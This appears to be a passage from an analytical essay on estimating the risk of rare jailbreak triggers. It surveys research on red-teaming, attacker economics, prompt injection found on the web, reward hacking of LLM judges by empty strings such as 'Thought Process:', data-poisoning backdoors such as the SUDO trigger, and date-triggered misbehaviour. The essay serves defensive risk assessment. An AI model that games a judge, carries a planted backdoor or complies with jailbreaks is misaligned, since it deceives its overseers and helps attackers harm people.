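Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's logs. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether public conversations from WildChat could be used instead. They replayed about 100,000 of these conversations, from 2023 and 2024, with five OpenAI models and compared the resulting failure rates with those in real traffic.

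Forecasts from the public WildChat conversations were more accurate than the age of the data would suggest, and 95% of them came within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Williams and colleagues found an average error of 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent OpenAI data. The WildChat forecasts also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

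It did much worse on failures involving tools and long tasks, such as misstating a tool's output or falsely claiming to have finished work, with errors about 37 times larger than for the other categories. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting, so the sample offers few chances to fail at a long task. A failure needs a rate of about 3 in 100,000 to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 100,000, and B's rate is 15 times lower than that.

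Sheahan and Carroll also sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. They compared their ranking of the models with one from Petri, a tool from Anthropic that stages artificial high-stakes situations. For the 11 models in both, the rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs. So a developer can learn something about ordinary behaviour from an unrealistic test, which counts a little against premise 4. Sheahan and Carroll also offer a more cautious explanation, that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common faults, such as making things up, that any test would detect. Petri's situations are also in readable language, so the agreement may not extend to tests that use gibberish.

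### Searching for kinds of question

The model handles nearly all the queries in a random replay well. Rahn and colleagues instead search over kinds of question, which aims to find rare failures with fewer queries while keeping those queries realistic.

They collected 1.4 million public user queries and had a language model describe each one in sentences such as "The query asks about dogs". They then trained one model to write realistic categories made up of such sentences, and another to write realistic queries for a given category. A third model scores how badly a reply violates a principle, such as that the assistant should not support illegal behaviour.

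They search in two ways. In the first, they train the category writer to produce categories that draw worse replies, but leave the query writer unchanged so that the search can't drift into contrived wording. In the second, they keep the five queries with the worst replies so far, ask a language model what those queries have in common, and try new queries that share some or all of those features.

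With about 100,000 queries to the target model, both searches found much worse categories than random sampling. For Llama 3.1 8B, the best random category had an average score of 2.9 on the principle against AI supremacy, while the searches reached 11.7 and 10.9 (the scores have no fixed unit). Rahn and colleagues liken the random baseline to simulating a deployment, so the gap roughly measures how much a targeted search can gain over random replays.

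Some of the failures they found are surprising. When asked for a list of prison survival items with short descriptions, GPT-4.1 Mini often recommended contraband such as improvised blades, although it sometimes suggested "mental resilience". When asked for ten "grey market" car business ideas, Claude Opus 4.1 suggested felonies such as insurance fraud, even though the term refers to trade that is unofficial but legal.

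Without a filter, Rahn and colleagues' searches often returned categories in which users seemed to be trying to jailbreak the model. They consider these categories useful to developers, but they wanted failures on innocent questions, so they gave the lowest possible score to queries that asked too openly for bad behaviour. A search with this filter would probably not return C, and a query writer trained on public chats would hardly ever write A.

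The search also doesn't measure how common a category is. The car-business category combines five features, including a minimalist style and exactly ten items. Each extra feature may make failures more likely, but it also shrinks the share of users who ask such a question, and only the first effect improves the score.

B could be hard to find because the searches test only 16 queries from a category, and with a failure rate of 2% there is a 72% chance that all 16 replies would be acceptable. The score might still show that some were close to failing. Once the developer has a description of B, however, they can easily count such questions in the logs, which gives the 1,000 a day. Testing a few thousand more gives the 2%. A targeted search and a log can together provide an estimate that neither could provide alone, without any gibberish.

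### Investigator models and the propensity bound

Li and colleagues train investigator models to search for individual prompts instead of categories. Getting a reply from a prompt is easy, but working out a prompt from a reply is hard, so the researchers feed ordinary prompts to the target model, record its replies, and train the investigator on the reversed pairs to guess the prompt from the reply. They then have it write several prompts for each target reply and reward the ones that make the reply more likely. With no further training, some investigators mostly learned to write "repeat after me" followed by the target reply. Further rounds penalise prompts that earlier rounds would have produced, which forces the investigator to find other approaches.

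This works when the target model sometimes produces the unwanted reply. If the behaviour is too rare to appear in any sampled reply, every prompt gets the same score and the investigator has nothing to learn from. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, addressed this problem in 2025 with the propensity bound, a lower limit on how strongly a prompt elicits a behaviour.

*Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) explains how to compute it. A second model, the proposal, writes replies that show the behaviour more readily than the target's would. Each reply gets a score for how well it matches the behaviour, plus a correction for how likely the target would have been to write it:

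score(x, y) + log p(y | x) − log g(y | x)

Here p is the target's probability of writing reply y to prompt x, and g is the proposal's. The bound is the average of this sum over the proposal's replies. A prompt can therefore score better by making a harmful reply more probable, even if the target has never written one.

The propensity bound is a lower limit because an average of logarithms can never exceed the logarithm of the average. Suppose the proposal produces only two replies, both harmful, each half the time. The target produces one with a probability of 0.1% and the other with a probability of 0.001%, so its chance of a harmful reply is at least 0.101%. Dividing the target's probabilities by the proposal's gives ratios of 0.002 and 0.00002. Importance sampling takes their ordinary average, which is 0.101%. The propensity bound averages their logarithms and converts the result back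 to a probability, which gives 0.02%. Because the bound can be too low, it is a cautious basis for claiming that a behaviour can occur but a poor one for claiming that a model is safe.

Transluce says in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* that its agents used the bound to write realistic prompts for open models including Llama 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3. In some cases, the models encouraged self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming messages. A real user could trigger these failures by accident. But an investigator that writes only realistic prompts will miss any failure that only nonsense can trigger.

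Even when a prompt is realistic, we don't know how often users will write it. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk about Transluce's work, Schwettmann (2025) says that these techniques don't show how likely the situations are in the real world. Schwettmann suggests measuring the behaviour in real user data, or building simulated users where no data are available. Either could work for a prompt that resembles what people already write. But logs from before anyone has published A will contain no cases of it, so they can't be used to predict whether attackers will ignore the suffix or paste it in every day.

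## Weighting failures that attackers can choose to trigger

An attacker who has the trigger string can paste it after every request, however rare the string is in ordinary use. Attackers are therefore an exception to premise 3 of the zero-weight argument, the premise that nobody and nothing else will supply the trigger.

The developer still needs to estimate what share of attackers' attempts will fall in A's failure region. That share depends on how A compares with the attackers' other options, including what each costs to find, what access and skill the search requires, how reliably it works, and whether other people can copy it or use it on other models.

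### What a trigger costs an attacker

Suppose an attacker wants n harmful replies. It takes f minutes to find a method and u minutes to make each attempt, and each attempt works with probability r. The average cost of a harmful reply, in minutes, is then

f/n + u/r

C needs almost no search because anyone can make up a role-play. If an attempt takes a minute, C takes 1/0.3, or about 3.3 minutes, per harmful reply. A takes 1/0.8, or 1.25 minutes, plus a share of the time spent finding it. If finding A took ten hours, A is faster only for someone who wants more than 288 harmful replies. If it took five minutes on a website, A is faster from the third reply onwards.

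The time needed to find A can therefore fall suddenly from hours to minutes, without any change to the model. The difficulty also varies between attackers. Someone who can't inspect the model's internals may be unable to run the search at all, and will have to copy a string or hope that one found on another model works.

Researchers tend to assume well-equipped attackers. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 271 people who build AI systems in industry and asked what outsiders can access. They found that published attacks often need more information or more queries than a real system would allow. Even so, all six attack types they examined were possible against some of the systems. They did not invite people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so the results apply more to companies' own models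 than to public chatbots, which anyone can query.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, look at costs from the defender's side. They ask how much accuracy a company should give up for a model that resists attacks. If a mistake costs the same whether or not an attacker caused it, and training costs nothing extra, the company breaks even when

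z = a · p

where a is the ordinary model's accuracy, p is the share of inputs that are attacks, and z is the accuracy lost. With 95% accuracy and 1% attacks, the resistant model has to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth having. If attacks were only 0.1% of inputs, as in the example with 10 million queries, the company could afford to lose less than a tenth of a percentage point.

Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies shouldn't build such models, especially since training them can cost 100 to 1,000 times as much. But they acknowledge that attacks can be far more costly than ordinary mistakes. For example, a bank can often recover a loan it approved in error, unless a fraudster has already moved the money abroad. If a successful attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary mistake, their equation allows a loss of about 8.6 percentage points, even when only 0.1% of inputs are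 attacks. So attacks being rare isn't enough reason to ignore them.

### The case for a low weight

Most of the evidence suggests that attackers prefer simple methods. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) contrasts the powerful algorithms in research papers with the simple tactics people use against deployed systems. (White-box searches use gradients to identify which changes look promising.) One of its case studies concerns 100 phishing pages that may have been designed to fool a detector. Their makers had used tricks such as cropping, masking or stretching a company's logo.

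*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* dates from the start of the chatbot era, but little has changed since in at least one field, network intrusion detection. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats Apruzzese and colleagues' observation that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker ever using gradients to evade intrusion detectors. It gives three reasons why this would be hard: attackers can't see the detector's gradients, these detectors aren't designed for outsiders to query, and the traffic features they examine are so closely linked and constrained that attackers can't alter them freely. Only the first of these reasons applies to a commercial chatbot.

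Microsoft's red team reached a similar view after testing more than 100 products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., 2025) reports that basic techniques often work as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. One model that could read images usually refused illegal requests typed as text, but often complied when the team placed the same instructions on a picture. In another operation, the team wrote prompts by hand to discover a product's internal functions, had the product write a script that called those functions, and used the script to extract private user data.

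Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend testing simple techniques first, because real attackers are more likely to try them. They also note that hand-written jailbreaks circulate much more widely on online forums than suffixes do. The forum observation is better evidence of what attackers do, because a professional red team's choice of methods mainly shows what works for professionals.

*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) reports on a red-teaming challenge at Sapienza University of Rome, in which 48 master's students tried to make a small Italian chatbot misbehave in two-hour sessions. They produced 1,364 dialogues, of which 696 (51%) used impersonation or a fictional scenario, which is C's approach.

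That figure may understate the appeal of suffixes, because the students lacked the time and computing resources to run an automated search. They were allowed to paste in triggers that other researchers had published, and relied mainly on these in 51 dialogues (3.7%). Twelve of the 51 succeeded (23.5%), the highest rate of any category, compared with 15.1% for impersonation and fiction. With so few dialogues, the true rate could be from about 14% to 37%, so the ranking is uncertain. But the students' use of published triggers does show that people who can't find a trigger themselves will sometimes use someone else's.

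### Attackers' behaviour in 2026

Students in a class are a poor substitute for criminals. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) studied what people on cybercrime forums write about AI. They collected 97,895 threads from November 2022 to December 2025, used software to sort them by topic, and read about 3,200 closely. They later added threads up to July 2026.

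Forum users share and request jailbreaks for ChatGPT and other mainstream models, but Hughes and colleagues found no notable discussion of complex adversarial prompting, which they attribute to the users' generally low technical skill. One user described jailbreaking as social engineering, in which you start with a harmless topic and slowly lead the model towards the forbidden one. Many users don't need a jailbreak, because they mostly want help with ordinary programming.

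Jailbreaks became harder to find after late 2024 and usually worked for only a few days or a week. Many users responded by sharing established jailbreaks for open models that they could run on their own computers. These models are slower and less capable, but their developers can't update them to block a jailbreak. In 2026 the methods for commercial models became more elaborate. One method switches from a weaker model to a stronger one partway through a reply.

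Other attackers plant instructions in web pages and wait for an AI system to read them. *AI threats in the wild* (2026) describes Google's search for such instructions in a public archive that adds two to three billion pages a month. Most of the instructions it found were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or requests that AI systems leave the site alone. A few were meant to steal data or delete files, but they looked more like experiments than serious attacks. Google found no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

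However, malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and Google expects attacks to grow in number and sophistication. AI systems have become more valuable targets, and attackers have begun using AI agents to reduce their costs.

Google's search could not have shown whether anyone was planting gibberish, because it began by looking for common phrases such as "if you are an AI". A page with a nonsense trigger would have come up only if it also contained one of those phrases. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes a search by the security company Forcepoint, published in the same week, that also relied on readable phrases.

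There is some evidence that skilled attackers use unreadable text. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks, mostly from experienced red-teamers who had attacked deployed safeguards, and 19 of the jailbreaks used ciphers.

### Why attackers may use suffixes later

The simplest explanation for the lack of suffixes on forums is that attackers have had easier options. In the cost example, someone who wants a single phishing email has no reason to run a ten-hour search while a role-play works about one time in three. The lack of suffixes therefore suggests that role-plays are easier today, but it doesn't show what the same person would do if role-plays stopped working.

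Forums are also an incomplete record. Hughes and colleagues did not study organised crime groups or states, which have more money and skill. People with a method that works may also keep quiet about it. In a thread about making money with AI-generated influencers, one user remarked that the successful few would never want to attract attention. Hughes and colleagues reply, reasonably, that forum users gain status by showing off methods that work, so if many were succeeding with a new technique, some would probably say so.

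Attackers also don't need to compute gradients if somebody else already has. According to Hughes and colleagues, new kinds of attack rarely if ever originate in the cybercrime underground, which lacks the money and skills for research. They come from academics, security companies and governments, and criminals adapt them. Since the 1990s, beginners have used other people's tools without understanding them. The sellers of one chatbot advertised for cybercrime eventually admitted that it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT, and that anyone could get the same results with a well-known jailbreak.

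This makes publication more important for A than the difficulty of the search. If a red team publishes the string, the least skilled attacker can use it as easily as the most skilled. Nonsense prompts often stop working when a single token changes, but that hardly matters to someone who copies and pastes. It does make an exact string easy for the developer to block, so a published one might not work for long. If it worked for five days at eight successes a day, it would succeed 40 times. Blocking it would leave the rest of A's failure region, though, and anyone able to run the search could look for another string there.

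Anyone can search for suffixes on an open model without the developer's permission. If suffixes still transferred to commercial chatbots as they did in 2023, keeping a model's internals secret would offer little protection. But Wallace and colleagues report poor transfer for newer models, which is a good reason to give less weight to a string found on somebody else's model. A developer could test this by searching for suffixes on several open models and trying them on its own model.

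If the developer's own model is open, a suffix may add less risk than it would to a closed model, even though anyone can search the open model for as long as they like and the developer can't see what they send or withdraw downloaded copies. A person with that much access can also remove the model's tendency to refuse, as researchers do when they make unsafe copies for testing, and then a plain request works without a suffix.

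### How A's weight changes when C is fixed

Suppose A has become public, and attackers use it in 0.1% of their 10,000 daily attempts. Eight of those ten attempts (80%) succeed. Attackers use C in 20% of attempts, and 600 of those 2,000 (30%) succeed. If every success does the same harm, C matters 75 times as much as A, and A matters less than B, which causes 20 failures a day.

The developer then trains the model to resist C. Most of C's users give up, move to another company's model or try some other jailbreak, but a tenth of them switch to A. Their 200 attempts bring A's total to 210 a day, of which 80%, or 168, succeed. The suffix and the model's response to it are the same as before, but A now causes 21 times as many failures as it did and more than eight times as many as B.

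Nobody has measured what share of attackers would switch, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Share of C's users who switch to A | Daily attempts with A | Daily successes with A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 8 |
| 1% | 30 | 24 |
| 10% | 210 | 168 |
| 37.5% | 760 | 608 |
| All | 2,010 | 1,608 |

Before the repair, A and C together produced 608 successes a day. If 37.5% of C's users switched to A, the total would stay the same, and if more did, it would rise, because A works more often than C. The forum evidence suggests that many attackers would go to an open model instead, which makes the upper rows of the table more plausible. This developer's risk estimate would then exclude their harmful requests, even though the open model might still fulfil them.

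The table assumes that people who switch make as many attempts as before, but some might stop once they had what they wanted. The tenth of C's users who switched were getting about 60 successes from their 200 attempts. If they also stopped at 60 successes with A, A's total would be 68 successes a day instead of 168.

A therefore has no single correct weight. If the developer fixes A first and its few users give up, the fix prevents eight successes a day, and fixing C afterwards prevents 600. Fixing C first prevents only 440, because 160 successes move to A. Fixing A afterwards then prevents 168. Both orders prevent 608 in total. An assessor who has to divide the total between the two findings could average the two orders, which gives 88 to A and 520 to C. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value.

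To decide what to repair next, the developer should compare the expected harm with and without each repair, given the methods that currently work and a range of guesses about switching. An average isn't much help for this. On these numbers, C should come first by a wide margin. But a developer who had permanently removed A from consideration would expect eight successes a day after fixing C, when there would actually be 168. A red team that reports A can prevent this mistake even if no attacker is using the suffix yet.

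### The comparison with software flaws

Software companies have dealt with a similar problem for much longer. Researchers find far more security flaws than attackers ever use, and companies can't repair them all at once. The public catalogue of these flaws gives each one a CVE number.

*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) identified 495 flaws for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared in the first half of 2026. That was 1.4% of the number of flaws published in the same six months, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. The percentage fell because publication grew faster than exploitation. Newly exploited flaws rose by 10% from the previous six months, while published flaws rose by 45%. Attackers were no more likely to exploit flaws found with the help of AI. They had exploited 14 out of 1,061, or 1.3%.

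The 1.4% is a ratio between two different groups, since many of the 495 flaws had been published in earlier years. VulnCheck (2026), the security company that published Garrity's analysis, found that attackers had exploited about 1% of 2025's flaws by the end of that year. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* reports observed exploitation of about 6% of all published flaws. All three figures are low, but a flaw's chance of exploitation grows with time. According to Cyentia, 38% of current exploitation attempts target flaws that are more than ten years old.

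Published attack code doesn't guarantee that attackers will use a flaw either. VulnCheck tracked exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw, for about 10,480 of the flaws from 2025. Attackers used about 420 of that year's flaws before the year ended, so they used at most about 4% of the flaws with published exploits. Part of the reason is that many of the exploits, particularly those written by AI, didn't work.

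But attackers don't always wait for publication. VulnCheck (2026) reports in a second summary that 56.4% of the 2025 flaws used in ransomware attacks first became known because attackers were already exploiting them. About a third still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026. A developer can make the use of A less likely by keeping it secret, but someone else may still find it.

Security teams respond to these low rates by ranking flaws. Many used to rank them by severity alone, but fixing everything rated 7 or higher on the standard ten-point severity scale means fixing more than half of all published flaws. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) instead estimates how likely attackers are to use each flaw. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* describes the version released in June 2026, which scores more than 318,000 flaws and takes published exploit code into account.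 On a measure of how well it ranks exploited flaws above the rest, it scored 0.633, compared with 0.514 for the previous version. A random ranking would score about 0.025 and a perfect one 1.

A red team that ranks its findings by attack success rate makes much the same mistake as a company that ranks flaws by severity. Both measure what an attack could do and leave out whether anyone will attempt it. A developer could build a score like EPSS for jailbreaks, based on whether a string is public, what access a person needs to find another, how many attempts it takes, and whether it works on several models. The developer would also need records of which jailbreaks attackers used. EPSS has the advantage of such records for software flaws. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* reports evidence of exploitation for around 12,000 flaws every month.

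The percentages for software flaws may not apply to suffixes. Turning a flaw into a working attack can take days of skilled work, while pasting a suffix takes seconds, so attackers might use a larger share of published suffixes. On the other hand, a ransomware gang can make millions from one flaw, and most people who jailbreak a chatbot get something much less valuable. The percentages also count any flaw that attackers have used at least once, whereas a risk estimate depends on how often they use each one.

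Still, a borrowed percentage is a better starting point than zero. If A has just become public and nobody has used it yet, a developer might assume a 4% chance that attackers will start using it, the same as for a software flaw with a published exploit. If they would then succeed eight times a day, the expected number of successes is about 0.3 a day. If the developer has already fixed C, so that attackers using A would succeed 168 times a day, the expected number is about seven a day.

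The developer can soon replace this guess with a count by having a program search the logs for a known string every day. The count would miss attackers who found a different string in the same failure region through their own search.

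## Odd inputs supplied by training, poisoned data or a changed setting

Premise 3 is that neither human attackers nor anything else will supply the trigger. This could be false even if every attacker preferred role-plays, because models also receive text from other programs, and an input that is rare this year may be common in a few years.

### A training run that found a judge's weakness

Post-training can require scores for far more answers than people could read, so developers often use a second language model to judge them. This judge receives a question, an answer and a reference answer, and outputs yes or no. The model being trained gets a reward for each yes.

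Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe a failed run of this kind. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with the larger Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, and the smaller model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, the trained model replied with only "Thought Process:" 94% of the time. Most of its other replies were similar openers, such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of these empty replies correct.

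Nobody had been looking for a flaw in the judge. If a tester had tried "Thought Process:" as a complete answer before the run, they might have dismissed the result, thinking no model would submit that. But training made it the usual answer, because it earned the reward and was much easier to produce than a solution.

The researchers then tried ten empty answers on five sets of questions. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The others were the two openers above and the word "solution" in four languages. The table gives the false-positive rate, which is the share of questions on which the judge accepted an empty answer as correct. The averages and worst cases cover all ten answers and all five sets.

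| Judge | Lone colon, school arithmetic | Lone colon, olympiad-level maths | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 89% | 94% | 81% | 95% |
| Llama 3 8B | 85% | 90% | 77% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 91% | 49% | 67% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 24% | 1% | 15% | 54% |
| Omni-Judge | 17% | 14% | 14% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23% | 6% | 13% | 31% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 15% | 50% | 12% | 58% |
| General-Verifier | 1% | 6% | 10% | 87% |
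| o1 | 17% | 0% | 6% | 37% |
| Multi-sub RM | 0% | 0% | 1% | 12% |

Most of these judges grade ordinary answers well. Llama 3 70B was right 92.5% of the time on a public benchmark for judges, so a developer who checked only its accuracy would have had no warning. Testing one odd string isn't enough either. General-Verifier rejected nearly every answer that was just a colon, but accepted "Thought process:" on 87% of the olympiad-level problems.

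To fix the fault, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini solve 20,000 problems step by step, kept only the first sentence of each solution, and labelled it a wrong answer. They added these sentences to 160,000 graded answers and trained two new judges on the result. The smaller judge accepted an empty answer at most 2.9% of the time and the larger one at most 5.4%, although none of the ten test strings appeared in the added sentences. Both still agreed well with human graders. The added sentences explain only part of the improvement, because Multi-sub RM, which was trained on the 160,000 answers alone, already had a low rate. A fixed list of ten strings is also an easier test than a training run, which keeps producing new ones.

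The judge's error rate also depends on its prompt. When Qwen2.5-72B was shown only the answer and the reference, without the question, its average false-positive rate on school arithmetic fell from 88% to zero. On one of the two sets of general reasoning questions it fell from 51% to 5%, but on the other only from 62% to 50%. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote of five verdicts raised the false-positive rate on arithmetic.

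### Which odd strings training will find

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a similar failure with less readable strings in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They fine-tuned a small judge to recognise correct maths answers that a rule-based checker had missed, and the share it recognised rose from 49% to 62%. But about 450 steps into a training run that used this judge, the rewards rose sharply while GPT-4o's scores for the same answers did not. The model being trained was submitting a single "{" or long stretches of gibberish, and the judge was marking them correct.

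Before fine-tuning, the judge also accepted gibberish in about 21% of the team's tests. A model trained against that version never exploited the weakness. So not all of a judge's odd failures matter, and the false-positive rate alone doesn't show which ones do.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict which failure a model will exploit first from a quantity they call exposure:

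exposure = N · p · FPR

N is the number of answers the model writes in each training step, p is the share of those answers that are the odd string before training starts, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate on that string. Exposure is therefore the number of times per step that the judge rewards the string at the start of training. It has the same form as the risk formula, with the model in training supplying the inputs and the judge as the system that fails.

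The team trained a small model against seven judges and tracked 14 kinds of empty answer. The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The answer it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest false-positive rate in only six. The model never learned to exploit an answer that started with fewer than 1.92 rewards per step.

Difficulty also mattered: exploitation occurred only on hard questions, where a model has few legitimate ways to earn a reward. The training program compares eight answers to the same question and reinforces those that beat the group's average, so an accepted "{" gets more weight when fewer of the other answers succeed. By the study's formula, that weight is about 2.5 if the "{" is the only success, but only about 0.5 if six of the eight answers succeed.

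Lyu and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on data in which each of the 14 kinds of answer made up between 0.3% and 4% of the examples, because the original model rarely produced them. Only 19 of its 174,760 answers fell into any of the 14 kinds. Even a judge that accepted all of them would have given only about one reward every 36 steps, and the original model exploited nothing in 300 steps. The runs that Zhao and Huang describe needed no such preparation, perhaps because a model that is about to reason often writes "Thought process:" anyway.

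Training can make a rare string common, but only if the model already produces it occasionally. A 20-token suffix with a probability of 10^-80 will never appear in a training run, so it can never be rewarded. The long gibberish in Huang and colleagues' run differs because the judge accepted many different strings, and the model only had to produce one of them. The relevant probability is that of the whole failure region, as it is with ordinary users.

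Automated prompt rewriting can also do this. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that rewrote prompts to improve an agent's score. It learned to put a stock preamble, full of terms the judge rewarded, before every explanation. The preamble was readable but added nothing. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a model trained against a small judge began to produce excessive brackets and invented HTML tags, and a change to the training method largely prevented this.

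The harm in these cases was mostly a spoiled training run, which a developer can notice and redo. The harm would be worse if the judge scored safety instead of mathematics, since a model might learn to satisfy the judge without becoming safer. A developer who uses a model as a judge in training should count its failures on odd strings, and can reasonably rank them by exposure. If the model only answers people's questions, no training program sends it strings, so this mechanism adds nothing to finding A.

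### Triggers planted in training data

An attacker can also build a trigger into a model before anyone uses it. Developers collect pre-training text from the public web, so anyone who publishes web pages can add to it. If enough pages show a certain phrase followed by a certain kind of text, the model learns to produce that kind of text after the phrase. Unwanted behaviour that appears only when the trigger is present is called a backdoor.

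The attacker has good reason to choose a trigger phrase that ordinary text almost never contains. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) assume in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the backdoor must stay covert, so the model must behave normally when the trigger is absent. If "good morning" triggered the backdoor, the developer's first tests would reveal it. A common phrase would also appear in many innocent documents, which would teach the model to continue it normally and counteract the attacker's documents.

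A competent attacker would therefore aim for a trigger that rarely appears in ordinary use, which is the property that counts as reassuring under premise 2. Accidental gibberish triggers are also rare, so a trigger's rarity doesn't rule out that someone planted it. If a red team discarded all its rare findings, it would throw out any well-made backdoors among them.

Souly and colleagues (October 2025), including researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

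Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of normal text, then the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets), then 400 to 900 random tokens. If the backdoor worked, the finished model would produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers tested this on 300 passages by measuring how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output. The text was already visibly worse when perplexity rose by 50.

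The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. These results suggest that an attacker needs roughly the same number of documents whatever the size of the model.

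The researchers chose to plant a harmless behaviour because they could measure it during pre-training, before the model had learned to refuse anything. Anthropic acknowledges that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as getting past safety training.

A separate experiment came closer to finding A. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a mix of examples. In some, the model refused a harmful request. In others, three Latin-sounding words followed the request and the model complied. The model learned to comply when those words were present, and mostly still refused when they were missing or replaced by similar-looking words. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. But the attacker needs access to the developer's fine-tuning data, and getting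 that is harder than publishing a web page.

A backdoor planted on the web also has to survive post-training, and the ones Souly and colleagues planted in pre-training did not. They cite one earlier study in which jailbreak backdoors mostly disappeared and another in which backdoors added to a Claude model by fine-tuning persisted. So there is good evidence that a few hundred documents can plant a trigger, but much weaker evidence that it would still work in a finished chatbot.

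If a model had learned a trigger from poisoned data, the attacker wouldn't have to type it. Anthropic suggests that somebody could put a trigger on a website to make models useless whenever they retrieve the page. Ordinary users would then set it off by asking about the site. If one in 100,000 of the example model's 10 million daily queries led it to such a page, a string that had never appeared in the logs would arrive 100 times a day. Users could also supply a trigger unknowingly through their sentence structure, writing style or punctuation. Souly and colleagues list these possibilities and point out that such a trigger could single out a group of users who write alike.

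A's suffix works only after a harmful request, so a web page that contained only the suffix would do nothing to a user who wanted a recipe. The developer should still find out whether the suffix was planted, since that would mean somebody intends to use it. One way to check is to search the training data. A planted suffix would probably appear in many documents, next to the behaviour it triggers, whereas one that a red team's program assembled token by token should hardly ever appear. Finding nothing isn't conclusive, because Souly and colleagues cite a method that teaches a model to respond to a prompt that its training data never contains.

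### Cues that become common when the world changes

The previous two mechanisms require a process or a person to favour the trigger. An input can also become common simply because time passes.

In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about work at the Alignment Research Center, Hilton (2025) illustrates this with a model that checks every input for signs of the current year. The model behaves exactly as its developer wants unless the year is 2032, in which case it does something completely different.

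Suppose that one in a billion of today's queries would convince this model that it was 2032. The chatbot with 10 million queries a day would receive one such query about every 100 days. From the first weeks of 2032, nearly every query could trigger the failure. The elicitation probability on those inputs would be the same as before, but the inputs would be far more common. An estimate based on today's logs would miss this change and give the failure almost no weight.

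Testers would struggle to find this failure by writing inputs themselves. They could change the dates on old newspaper articles, but a capable model might notice other details that didn't fit, such as the president's name. Hilton proposes that they randomise the details they can't predict, so that at least a few of the articles would be convincing. They would then estimate the chance of failure across the whole set, using methods like those the center has tested on small models, without having to find a convincing article.

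One audience member asked why the probability of a failure on ordinary inputs should be any guide to a later, more hostile set of inputs. Hilton replied that adversarial training has the same difficulty, because testers always have to come up with plausible situations, but he wasn't sure this was a very good answer. It leaves a gap, because an input with a probability of one in a billion could be a cue that will later be very common or a string that nobody will ever send, and we can't tell which from the probability alone.

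Most gibberish triggers are strings that nobody will ever send. A change in the world can make a rare input common, as when the date changes for every user at once, but it is hard to think of an event that would make people add the same 20 tokens of nonsense to their queries unless somebody told them to. The possibility of such changes is therefore a strong reason to worry about rare inputs in general, but a weak reason to worry about a typical gibberish suffix.

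But some strings that look like gibberish in testing become common later. "Covid-19" would have looked like a meaningless code to a tester in 2018, and two years later it was all over users' queries. New product names and error messages also catch on, if less dramatically. The Alignment Research Center gives an example in which a model waits to do harm until it sees the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it expects somebody to solve one day. The solution might look like random characters, but the model would take it as a sign that time had passed. A red team is unlikely to find this trigger, though, because it would have to solve the puzzle first.

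Rewording is the simplest way to tell a cue from an accident. The 2032 model should fail on a calendar entry, a news report and a dated email, because they all indicate the same year. A typical gibberish trigger has no meaning to preserve, and changing one token often stops it working. If a trigger still works after testers replace all its words with synonyms, it is probably a cue. The test can't rule out that a trigger was planted, because the planted Latin-sounding words also had to be almost exactly right to work.

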